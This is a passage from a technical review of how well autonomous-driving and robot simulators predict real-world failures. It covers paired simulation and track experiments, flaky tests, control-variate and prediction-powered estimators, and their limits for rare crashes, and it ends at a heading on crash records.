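The tests covered one situation, in which the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Runs differ in when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A run counts as a failure if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, so a run can fail without a collision.

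The team simulated 1,294 combinations, drawn evenly from chosen ranges, and 2% failed. They then picked seven cases for the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but were close to failing ones, and two that had passed comfortably. They ran these cases 23 times in total, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Failures on the track |
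|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Pass | 5 | 15 | 1 near miss |

About 63% of the simulated failures repeated on the track failed again, and 93% of the repeated passes passed again. These figures suggest that the simulator is good at identifying which cases to test on the track. They give much less support to a claim that the real failure rate is low. If all 1,294 cases behaved like the repeated ones, the real failure rate would be 0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067, or about 7.8%, nearly four times the simulated rate. More than four-fifths of those failures would come from cases that passed in simulation.

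The false-pass term comes entirely from one near miss, and without it the estimate would fall to 1.25%. The 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate is 28% if the 15 runs are independent. But the runs repeat only five cases, and counting a case as failed if any of its runs fails raises the bound to 66%.

The choice of cases biases the estimate in an uncertain direction. Three of the five passing cases lay near failing ones, where a small difference can change the verdict, so one in 15 is probably too high for simulated passes in general. But the team also left out a second group of simulated failures because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them, so the simulator's accuracy on those cases is unknown. The 1,294 cases also follow ranges that the team chose, not how often pedestrians hesitate on real roads.

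Staging a scenario on a track also introduces errors. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so an operator started it by hand when a countdown ended. In five runs of one case, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of the disagreement may come from the track equipment rather than the simulator.

Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the timings achieved on the track. They measured the difference between two of the car's paths as the largest deviation in position or timing, in metres or seconds. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on this measure, while repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

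Matching results can also have different causes. One scenario that failed in simulation also failed twice on the track. In the first track failure, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and the car hit the dummy. The team blamed the second on the planning software, which typically failed by switching between giving way and driving on. A contingency table counts both as confirmed failures, but repairing the planner would have fixed only the second.

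The track was also far simpler than a city street, with no other traffic, a dummy that walked in a straight line at 1 metre per second, and speeds under 30 miles per hour. Even if the simulated and track results matched perfectly, they would not show how well the simulator predicts failures in heavy traffic or rain. A large enough sample would also be hard to collect. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and 25 runs took another half day. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take 600 full days, not counting the set-up.

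### Experiments with small cars

Small model cars make it affordable to run hundreds of physical tests. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes an experiment with a 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre track. Three neural networks steered the car using camera images, which the researchers altered during the drive. Most alterations were ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise, fog or a change in brightness. The others were adversarial patterns, which an algorithm designs to make a particular network steer off course. The researchers ran every combination of network and alteration once in simulation and once on the real track, and counted a run as a failure if the car left the track, even briefly.

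| Alteration to the images | Pairs | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary corruptions | 285 | 197 (69%) | 206 (72%) |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation only | 45 | 27 (60%) | 38 (84%) |
| Reduced resolution only | 45 | 15 (33%) | 10 (22%) |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 32 (89%) | 22 (61%) |

Across all ordinary corruptions, the failure rates in simulation and reality differ by only 3 percentage points, but the individual results agree much less well. Of 86 combinations that passed in simulation, 25 failed in reality, a false-pass rate of 29%. About 18 false alarms, which failed in simulation but passed in reality, offset most of these in the total. A comparison of overall failure rates, such as the one Zhao and colleagues propose, would not reveal this disagreement.

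Offsetting errors matter even to a developer who only wants the overall failure rate, because they cancel only for one mix of tests. In a test set made up of brightness, contrast and saturation changes, the simulated failure rate would be 24 points too low. With reduced resolution it would be 11 points too high, and with adversarial patterns 28 points too high. A simulator that gives the right failure rate on one test set can therefore give the wrong one under P.

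The researchers trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the software in the simulator and the software in the car shared a design but were not identical. Some of the mismatches may therefore reflect this difference in training rather than the simulator's errors.

The researchers also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat. They measured each network's uncertainty by how much its predictions varied when it processed the same image several times with random parts of the network switched off. Repeating only the passes with above-median uncertainty took 42 physical runs instead of 86 and caught 21 of the 25 false passes. This method finds false passes efficiently but overstates how common they are, since half of the selected passes failed in reality, compared with 9% of those left out and 29% overall. A developer who repeats only suspicious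 scenarios needs to correct for the selection before quoting a false-pass rate.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the source of such disagreements. They drove a small car around indoor tracks with obstacles and counted collisions and lane departures as failures. One driving system was a single neural network that turned camera images into steering commands. The other was modular, with separate software for detecting obstacles by lidar, planning a path and following it.

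They also tried an intermediate method called mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while software inserts simulated obstacles into the data from its own sensors.

| System and scenario | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, obstacles on or just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
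| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles on or just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The totals are again similar, with 5 failures in 29 simulated runs and 7 in 29 real ones. But no combination of system and scenario failed in both, so all five simulated failures were false alarms and the simulation predicted none of the seven real failures.

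The samples are small, with each of the six combinations repeated a few times. If the modular system were equally likely to fail on the bend in simulation and in reality, there would still be a 4% probability that all four failures in the 16 runs occurred in the real ones. The team also repeated the real runs until at least four had succeeded, so the observed failure rate depends partly on when they stopped.

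A further test makes chance a less likely explanation for the false passes. Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the modular system's obstacle detection and gave it the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated car had. The false passes had come from detection errors that the simulator did not reproduce. Track tests that bypass perception, such as the Michigan team's Lincoln tests, cannot reveal such false passes.

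Mixed-reality tests matched the number of real failures in all six combinations, which makes them a promising substitute for fully physical tests. But they used only one small car, moving at walking pace or slower, in two rooms with motion-capture cameras. A full-size car has different sensors, brakes and tyres, and it encounters hazards such as glare and spray that were absent from these rooms.

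### Different results from the same scenario

The same simulated scenario may pass on one run and fail on the next, which software testers call flakiness. This violates a paired test's assumption that each scenario has one verdict in simulation and one in reality. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing as possible causes. The driving software can also add variation. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of Apollo's simulated failures did not fully recur under identical settings, mainly because Apollo does not behave deterministically.

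Estimates of flakiness rates vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) estimates that 1% to 5% of tests are flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study of the CARLA simulator that found a third of driving scenarios potentially flaky. The two figures come from different test sets and definitions, so neither is a general rate.

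Flakiness can produce false passes even when a simulator matches the real failure probability. Suppose a vehicle has a 50% chance of failing a scenario, both in simulation and on the road. If testers run the scenario once in each, the results will disagree half the time, and half of the passes in simulation will be followed by failures on the road. Flakiness may partly explain the near miss in the Fremont experiment, because in the other two track runs of that case the car kept about the same distance from the pedestrian as in simulation.

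Repeating each scenario several times in both simulation and reality lets testers compare failure probabilities instead of single pass-or-fail results. With only a few repeats, the comparison is imprecise. Three passes in a row give a 95% upper confidence bound of 63% on the probability of failure in that scenario.

Some researchers discard flaky tests, as those who reported the 1% to 5% figure did when building their dataset. In a paired experiment, this would remove many borderline scenarios, where a small simulator error is most likely to change the verdict, so the remaining pairs would agree more often than a fair sample would. Keeping the flaky scenarios does not harm a failure-rate estimate as long as the simulator varies in the same way as reality, because θ can be an average of failure probabilities as well as of fixed verdicts.

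### One driving system in two simulators

Because physical tests are expensive, some researchers compare simulators with each other. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested a commercial pedestrian-warning system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two simulators that the car industry uses. In the simulated scenario, a pedestrian crossed a straight road in front of the car, and the system was supposed to warn the driver. The team counted a failure when the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had not detected them.

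A search algorithm generated 400 dangerous scenarios in each of two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. The system failed in 229 (57%) of the scenarios in PreScan and 236 (59%) in Pro-SiVIC. The team then ran each set in the other simulator.

| Scenarios from | Repeated in | Failures that recurred | Passes that became failures |
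|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 38 of 171 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 0 of 164 |

Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, the system detected a pedestrian it had missed in PreScan. The simulators therefore differed in both movement and sensor detection, even though Borg and colleagues had removed buildings and shadows to make the two scenes as similar as possible.

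Some of this disagreement comes from the search method. It looks for the worst scenarios in one simulator, so it tends to find those that the simulator's peculiarities make more severe, and these are likely to look milder elsewhere. The simulators might agree better on a random sample of pedestrian crossings. The experiment also can't show which simulator is closer to reality, because the team did not repeat any scenario on a road.

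Other researchers have tried to use disagreement between simulators as a warning. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) is based on the idea that a test result is more reliable if two simulators agree on it. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two general-purpose simulators together predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone. Those failures occurred in a third simulation, a digital copy of a physical car, not in the car itself.

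Requiring a scenario to pass in two simulators lowers the false-pass rate only to the extent that the simulators miss different failures. Suppose each simulator misses 10% of real failures. If the misses are independent, only 1% of real failures will pass in both. If both miss the same failures because neither models low sun on a wet road, requiring a pass in both is no safer than requiring a pass in one. Testers can find out which is the case only by repeating in reality the scenarios that pass in both simulators.

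### Smaller discrepancies and matching verdicts

Most research on the reality gap is about making simulation more realistic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies selected from 4,195 publications and sorts them by what each one measured. Of these studies, 76% aimed to reduce the gap, and some of those also aimed to measure it. A typical study might make simulated camera images look more like photographs, or adjust a model of the car's brakes to fit recorded data.

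The review groups measurements into four families: what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one family, and only three used all four. A study that measures only images can show that they have become more realistic, but not that the vehicle brakes or crashes in the same scenarios as before.

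Lambertenghi and colleagues describe how a discrepancy between simulation and reality may change the vehicle's behaviour, which may in turn change the test result. Each of these effects needs its own evidence. More realistic images may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the vehicle has little room to stop.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 33.3 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 34 metres away when the brakes engage in simulation, the car stops in time. If the real brakes engage 0.1 seconds later, the car travels 2 metres further and hits the pedestrian. If the pedestrian were 60 metres away, the car would stop in time with or without the delay.

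The 2025 experiment with the small car provides physical evidence for the same point. In one set of tests, the real car moved around the track while the driving system received simulated sensor data. This removed almost all of the simulator's errors in the car's movement, including a 45% error in the radius of left turns. Because the simulated images were still wrong, the neural network still failed all five runs with obstacles on or just after a bend, although it passed all five in reality.

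When the modular system received the true obstacle positions, the simulated and real verdicts agreed in every run, even though the simulated car still had errors in speed and turning. Those errors were too small to change the verdict on that track, but they might well change it on a tighter bend or at a higher speed.

A measure of realism can support a safety bound only after paired tests have shown that it predicts false passes in the scenarios the bound covers. The 2026 review calls for sets of paired tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail in simulation and reality, and that separate routine scenarios from those close to failure. It also recommends reporting false passes and false alarms separately, because a stricter pass mark in simulation reduces false passes but increases false alarms. For example, if simulated passes with a margin of at least 2 metres rarely fail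 on the track, a developer could treat every simulated pass with a smaller margin as unresolved.

There is little published material for such a collection, especially for full-size cars. Of the 235 studies in the review, 76 used a full-size vehicle. Only eight of the 235 reported a rate of passes, failures or human takeovers, and three of those eight used a full-size vehicle. These counts leave out some relevant experiments, such as the one by Fremont and colleagues, which the review lists under collision rates. The review covers only peer-reviewed publications in English from 2018 onwards, so it excludes paired tests that developers have kept private.

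## Combining simulated and real tests in one estimate

Paired tests show how closely simulated results follow real ones and how often the two verdicts disagree. If they follow closely, an analyst can use thousands of extra simulations to reduce the sampling error from a small number of real tests. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because the real tests measure its average error and the estimate corrects for it.

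### Control variates

A control variate is a cheap measurement that tends to rise and fall with an expensive one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use simulated results as control variates for real ones. The tester runs n scenarios both in reality and in simulation, which gives a real result Fᵢ and a simulated result Gᵢ for each. The tester also runs k extra scenarios in simulation only, with results G′ⱼ. A result can be a distance, a time, or 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimate of the average real result is:

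μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

The analyst chooses the number β. Writing F̄, Ḡ and Ḡ′ for the three averages makes the formula easier to interpret:

μ̂ = F̄ + β(Ḡ′ − Ḡ)

Suppose a vehicle keeps an average distance of 10 metres from the nearest car in 100 real scenarios. The simulator gives an average of 8 metres for the same scenarios and 9 metres for 10,000 extra ones. Ḡ′ and Ḡ both contain the simulator's 2-metre error, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The remaining 1-metre difference suggests that the 100 real scenarios happened to involve closer distances than usual. With β = 0.9, the analyst therefore raises the estimate from 10 to 10.9 metres.

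Luo and colleagues prove that the best β is k/(k + n) times the covariance of F and G, divided by the variance of G. The variance of the estimate is then:

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) · (1 − kρ²/(k + n)) · Var(F)

Var(F) measures how much real results vary from scenario to scenario, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to Var(F)/n, the variance of an ordinary average of n real tests. Splitting it into two parts shows what the simulations contribute:

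Var(μ̂) = Var(F) · [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + k)]

The simulator predicts a share ρ² of the variation in real results, and the estimate averages that share over all n + k scenarios. It averages the rest over only the n scenarios with real tests, so extra simulations cannot reduce the error from that part. With 100 pairs and unlimited simulations, the estimate is as precise as one from 133 real tests if ρ is 0.5, 526 if ρ is 0.9, and about 5,000 if ρ is 0.99.

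A developer can also use the formula to divide a budget between simulations and real tests, with a larger share going to real tests when the simulator is poor. If a real test costs 1,000 times as much as a simulation, the best mix is about 64 extra simulations per pair when ρ is 0.9, but only about 9 when ρ is 0.3.

### What the driving experiment measured

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker NVIDIA, tested the method on events from road tests of an autonomous vehicle. Their simulator rebuilds a recorded scene from the vehicle's sensor data. It replays the first 2 seconds of the recording, then lets the driving software control the simulated car for 8 seconds. They compared real and simulated values of the distance to the nearest other vehicle and the average deviation from the centre of the lane.

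| Events | Measurement | Pairs | Extra simulations | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | Nearest distance | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Intersections | Deviation from lane centre | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Curves | Nearest distance | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curves | Deviation from lane centre | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

Luo and colleagues calculate that, for the nearest distance at intersections, a tester without simulations would need 807 real events to match the precision of their 138 pairs. They get this figure from the measured 82.9% reduction in variance, as 138/(1 − 0.829) = 807. Using their stated correlation of 0.995 in the variance formula gives about 870. The maximum, with a perfect correlation, is 919, the total number of scenarios.

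Neither measurement records crashes, and a high correlation for distance does not show that the simulator can predict them. If the distances are in metres, the reported variance implies they typically varied by about 12 metres between events. Busy and empty intersections produce very different distances, and a simulator that starts from the recorded scene will reproduce most of that difference. At a correlation of 0.995, the typical remaining error is about 1.2 metres, which is small compared with 12 metres but large enough to turn a collision into a near-miss.

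An average distance also contains very little information about crashes. If the vehicle hit another car at one intersection in 1,000, instead of passing it at the estimated average distance of 9.6 metres, the average would fall by only about 1 centimetre. That is much smaller than the estimate's standard error, which was 42 centimetres even with the extra simulations.

The correlation was much lower for an event closer to a failure. In an experiment with nuPlan, a public driving dataset and simulator, Luo and colleagues used fixed-path simulations to estimate the results of reactive ones. Other road users follow fixed paths in the first kind, which takes less computation, and react to the vehicle in the second. For the share of intersection scenarios with a time to collision below 1 second, the correlation was about 0.43. With their 565 pairs and 1,320 extra fixed-path runs, the formula gives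 a 13% reduction in variance, which is about the precision that 84 more reactive runs would add.

When the correlation is low, Luo and colleagues train a neural network to predict the real result from the simulated one and other features of the scenario, then use its predictions in the formula in place of the simulated results. This uses up some of the pairs, because the analyst cannot use the same pairs to train the network and to correct its errors. The analyst can instead train the network on other types of scenario, which leaves all the target pairs for the estimate.

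Luo and colleagues tried this on a four-legged walking robot, where the correlation between simulated and real speed errors was only 0.07. A network trained on 50 of the 200 pairs of simulated and real tests raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance of the estimate fell by about 6%. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, that is equivalent to adding about 13 real tests to the original 200. Luo and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to 38% more real tests, but that figure compares 200 real tests with 145 pairs and leaves out the 50 pairs used to train the network.

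### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a way to combine a small set of reliable measurements with a large set of machine-learning predictions. With a simulator in place of the machine-learning model, the estimate starts from the simulated average and adds a correction:

μ̂ = Ḡ′ + (F̄ − Ḡ)

The correction, F̄ − Ḡ, is called the rectifier. The resulting estimate equals the control-variate estimate with β = 1. For pass/fail results, the rectifier is the number of false passes minus the number of false alarms, divided by the number of pairs.

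For example, a developer might test 200 scenarios both in simulation and on a track. Six fail in both, six fail only on the track, and two fail only in simulation. The developer then runs 20,000 extra simulations, and 5% fail. The rectifier is (6 − 2)/200, or 2 percentage points, so the estimated real failure rate is 7%. Its standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the 200 track tests alone. The simulations add about as much precision as 80 more track tests would.

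Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply the method to robot arms and call their version SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. In both reality and simulation, a robot arm then tried to pick up the objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They scored each attempt from 0 (failing to grasp the object) to 1 (complete success).

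The team tested two control programs. One had learned a single task, putting a tomato on a plate, from 200 demonstrations. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model the team had further trained on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 pairs and up to 700 extra simulations for the tomato program or about 2,100 for π0.

| Test | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real tests saved |
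|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program, other objects | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato program, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Since the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, reaching 0.16 with real tests alone would have taken about 82 trials.

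More simulations would not have helped much. When the team reused simulated objects to reach 50,000 runs for π0, the interval stopped shrinking at about 5,000 runs. By then, nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the rectifier, which depended on 60 real trials.

The estimator did not help in the test where the robot almost always succeeded. The real scores hardly varied, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, and subtracting its results doubled the variance. The same problem could arise with an autonomous vehicle that is ready for the road, because it also succeeds almost every time.

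Badithela and colleagues improved the correlation by controlling random variation. They used the same random seed in both settings and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions. Repeating simulations in this way requires no extra real tests, and it could help with driving scenarios whose results vary between runs.

### Confidence intervals for small samples

The two methods' confidence intervals are not equally reliable. SureSim builds its interval with a procedure that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed for averages of bounded quantities. The procedure requires only that results be independent and fall within known limits, such as 0 and 1, and its stated confidence level holds for any number of tests.

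Luo and colleagues calculate the variance of their estimate and convert it into an interval, for example with Chebyshev's inequality. The inequality holds for any distribution, but it requires the true variance, and the analyst has only an estimate from the same small sample. Badithela and colleagues object that this estimate can be too low, which makes the interval too narrow.

An experiment tested the objection by treating one simulator setting as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. The average of 400 held-out runs stood in for the true average. The control-variate intervals contained this average less often as the number of extra simulations grew. The held-out average has some sampling error, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematical argument.

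### Assumptions that survive a wrong simulator

The estimators stay valid when the simulator makes large errors, or even when its results are unrelated to reality. They are much more sensitive to how the tester chooses the scenarios. The paired and extra scenarios must both come from the operational distribution P. If the extra ones come from a different distribution Q, the estimate has a bias that no amount of testing removes:

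bias = β × (average simulated result under Q − average simulated result under P)

In the example with 200 track tests, 5% of the extra simulations failed. If the developer replaced them with a fuzzed test set in which 30% fail, the rectifier would still be 2 points, but the estimated failure rate would jump from 7% to 32%, although the vehicle hasn't changed. If both groups come from the fuzzed distribution, the estimate is valid for that distribution but not for the road. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers tend to collect data on interesting or dangerous scenarios, and suggest importance weighting as a possible remedy.

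An analyst can partly check this assumption by comparing the two groups' simulated results, since the same simulator produced both. In the first π0 test, the paired objects averaged 0.82 in simulation and the extra ones 0.77. The paired objects' real average was 0.83, so adjusting for this difference lowers the estimate to about 0.78. The adjustment is appropriate if the paired objects were easier by chance. But the extra objects came from a different collection, and if that collection is harder than the objects of interest, the adjustment introduces an error. Badithela and colleagues removed object types with no counterpart among the real ones, and they note that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

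The same problem can arise with driving data. Luo and colleagues allow the extra scenarios to come from tests of other systems or from human driving. If a developer's older recordings come mainly from one city and the new vehicle drives in another, the two groups of scenarios do not share a P. Comparing their average distances might reveal the difference, but comparing crash counts would not if crashes are too rare to appear in either group.

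The scenarios to repeat in reality must also be chosen at random. Repeating only suspicious passes, or leaving out scenarios that are hard to stage, biases the rectifier just as it biases a measured false-pass rate.

The results must also be independent. Luo and colleagues used events that did not overlap in time, but events from the same drive still share weather and lighting, so the 138 events may provide less information than the variance formula assumes.

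The real results must come from the vehicle under assessment, but the simulated ones can come from an older version of its software, as long as they come from the same source in both groups. Using an older version only lowers the correlation between simulated and real results, so an analyst can use old simulated results without assuming that the software has stayed the same.

### Why the methods fail for rare crashes

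Suppose a vehicle fails in one of every million scenarios. The probability that 138 paired tests contain no real failure is 99.986%. In that case every Fᵢ is zero, so the estimated variance of F and its estimated covariance with G are both zero. The correlation is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. The formula for β gives zero, which discards the simulations. The estimated failure rate is then zero with a standard error of zero, even though the result contains almost no information about the true rate.

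Prediction-powered inference has the same problem. If the simulator's failure rate is one in 10 million, the pairs will almost certainly contain no simulated failures either. The rectifier is then zero, so the estimate is one in 10 million, which is ten times too low. A valid confidence interval must allow for false passes that happened not to appear in the pairs. With 138 pairs and no disagreements, the 95% upper bound on the share of false passes is about 2.1%, or 21,000 times the true failure rate, and extra simulations cannot lower it.

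A good simulator would still help if the developer somehow knew how good it was. When failures are rare and equally common in simulation and reality, ρ is approximately the share of real failures that also occur in simulation. Measuring a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million scenarios with real tests alone. If 90% of real failures also occur in simulation and the developer can run unlimited simulations, 19 million pairs are enough.

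But those 19 million pairs would contain only about 19 real failures. If 17 of them also occurred in simulation, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion that occur in both would run from about 67% to 99%. At 67%, the developer would need about 55 million pairs instead of 19 million. Collecting enough failures to measure the correlation well would take so many real tests that the developer would already know the failure rate fairly accurately.

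Near-misses are more common than crashes, so their rate is easier to estimate. A precise near-miss rate can show which software version drives with less margin. To convert it into a crash rate, the analyst must also know how often that vehicle's near-misses become crashes, which the paired tests do not measure.

Another option is to choose pairs from dangerous scenarios and weight them by P/Q. This would produce more failures per test and could measure the simulator's accuracy in those scenarios. But as with importance sampling in simulation, a few tests without failures in ordinary scenarios would still leave a loose bound on failures there. Luo and colleagues leave targeted sampling and rare extreme outcomes for future work.

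### Risk estimation fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to compare simulated and road failure rates without pairing simulated tests with real ones. They say a simulator has risk estimation fidelity if the two estimated rates differ by no more than a tolerance ε, with probability at least 1 − α. In their near-miss example, ε is 0.02 and α is 0.05, and the improved simulator passes with 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, compared with 17 in 500 road scenarios.

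Both versions of the paper include this check, but only the first uses it to calculate an interval for the real failure rate. There, Zhao and colleagues take the 95% interval from 50,000 further simulations, 0.02685 to 0.02975, and extend it by 0.02 on each side, which gives 0.00685 to 0.04975. They give this combined interval a confidence of 90%, because the simulated interval and the fidelity check can each be wrong 5% of the time.

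The arithmetic is correct, but the simulations have not improved the estimate. The combined upper limit of 0.0498 is slightly lower than the 0.0499 from the 500 road scenarios alone, but the combined interval has 90% confidence and the road interval has 95%. At 90% confidence, the road data alone give an upper limit of 0.0473. The table compares 90% intervals and adds two hypothetical cases in which the developer also simulates the same 500 scenarios and uses control variates. The estimate stays at 3.4% in both.

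| Evidence | 90% interval for the near-miss rate |
|---|---|
| 500 road scenarios | 2.1% to 4.7% |
| Road scenarios and 50,000 simulations, with the fidelity check | 0.7% to 5.0% |
| Road scenarios and 50,000 simulations, paired, correlation 0.43 | 2.2% to 4.6% |
| Road scenarios and 50,000 simulations, paired, correlation 0.9 | 2.8% to 4.0% |

The interval is wide because the method checks the simulator against 500 road scenarios, and the tolerance ε must be large enough to cover their sampling error. Even a perfect simulator with unlimited runs could not pass with ε below about 0.016. Adding ε to the simulated interval therefore brings back the uncertainty of the road data. Zhao and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller ε to make the interval more useful, but this soon requires more road tests.

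The proof also has a gap. The definition concerns the difference between two estimates, but the combined interval requires a bound on the difference between the true failure rates in simulation and on the road. If the estimates would agree to within 0.02 in 95% of repetitions, the true rates would also have to be within 0.02 of each other. But the testers don't know that probability, so they calculate it by treating the observed difference, −0.005, as the true difference. The observed difference has a standard error of 0.0089, so the 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.0225 to 0.0125, which includes differences larger in magnitude than the 0.02 tolerance.

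An equivalence test would fix this for a single, planned comparison. The simulator passes only if the 90% interval for the true difference lies entirely within the tolerance. The improved simulator would narrowly pass, with an interval from −0.0197 to 0.0097. In the proposed procedure, though, the developers keep adding runs or changing the simulator until it passes, and they compare it with the same 500 road scenarios each time. If those scenarios contained unusually few near-misses, the developers would be tuning the simulator to a rate that is too low.

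Zhao and colleagues removed the combined interval from the second version. They now say that scaling up the simulations requires evidence that the simulator matches real operation, not just the available sample. That evidence would include the quality of the simulator's physical models. A Bayesian analysis, which they leave for future work, would combine it with test results. The second version also adds a step where the developer keeps checking the simulator against road data after deployment.

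### Simulation-gap functions

The methods above correct for a simulator's average error over many scenarios. Another approach tries to bound the simulator's error in every situation. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) does this for two simple machines. It compares the equations engineers use to design a controller with a detailed simulator whose results vary randomly, but it does not compare either one with a real machine.

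Let x be the state of the machine, such as its position and direction, and u the command it receives. The equations predict the next state as f(x, u), and the simulator produces f̂(x, u, w), where w stands for random effects such as sensor noise. For each state variable i, the simulation-gap function γᵢ is an upper bound on the difference between the equations and the simulator's average:

|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u, w)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

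The calculation has four steps:

1. The analyst covers the range of possible states with a grid of sample points, so that every state lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. The analyst runs the simulator many times for one time step from each point, with each command, and averages the results.
3. An optimiser finds the lowest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the measured differences with a margin for sampling error.
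4. The analyst adds further margins for sampling error and for the states between sample points.

The margin between points depends on Lipschitz continuity, the assumption that a change of size d in the current state changes the next state by at most L × d, for some fixed number L. The method also assumes a bounded range of states, a finite number of commands, and a known upper limit on the simulator's random variation. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate both L and that limit from data, so the guarantee depends on those estimates.

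Their larger example is a small wheeled robot with three state variables, two for position and one for direction. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position when its controller was designed without allowing for random variation. It had no collisions in 1,000 runs with a controller designed using the gap function. The other example is a pendulum with two state variables, its angle and angular velocity.

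Sangeerth and colleagues give a guarantee of 95.95% for the robot and 93.8% for the pendulum. These figures describe confidence in the gap function, not the share of runs that will be safe. The guarantee also covers only the average path, which can clear an obstacle even if some individual runs hit it. The 1,000 collision-free runs are separate evidence. By the rule of three, they put an upper bound of 0.3% on the collision probability from that starting position in the simulator.

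Even this limited guarantee warrants caution. The proof bounds the sampling error for each state and command separately, but the result is supposed to hold for all of them at once. The bound for the robot is also loose. At full speed, the robot moves at most 0.01 units per time step, yet the gap function allows an error of about 0.11 units in each direction.

The method is hard to extend to driving because of the number of sample points it needs. A volume calculation gives a minimum of 4.9 million points to cover the robot's three variables at the stated spacing. Running each of the 441 commands 1,000 times at every point would take about 2 trillion simulated steps, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 8.7 hours of data collection. In a traffic scene, ten other cars, each described by two position coordinates, a direction and a speed, have 40 variables between them. A grid with only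 ten values for each of those variables would have 10⁴⁰ points.

Complete driving software may also violate the smoothness assumption. In the Michigan turning-car case, Autoware braked in two runs but not in a third that began almost identically. A value of L large enough to allow for such a jump would make the bound useless unless the sample points were extremely close together.

Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap with real-world data in future work. To repeat their procedure on a physical vehicle, testers would have to return it to each state many times for every command. This is possible for a pendulum on a bench but not for a car in traffic.

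## Crash records of vehicles on public roads

A driverless fleet in commercial service encounters scenarios as often as they occur in real traffic, so its crash record measures the road failure rate without importance weights or a simulator. The record can also be used to check predictions from simulation. Both uses require crashes to be counted consistently, which is hard because driverless fleets and human drivers report crashes under different rules.

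### How IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers

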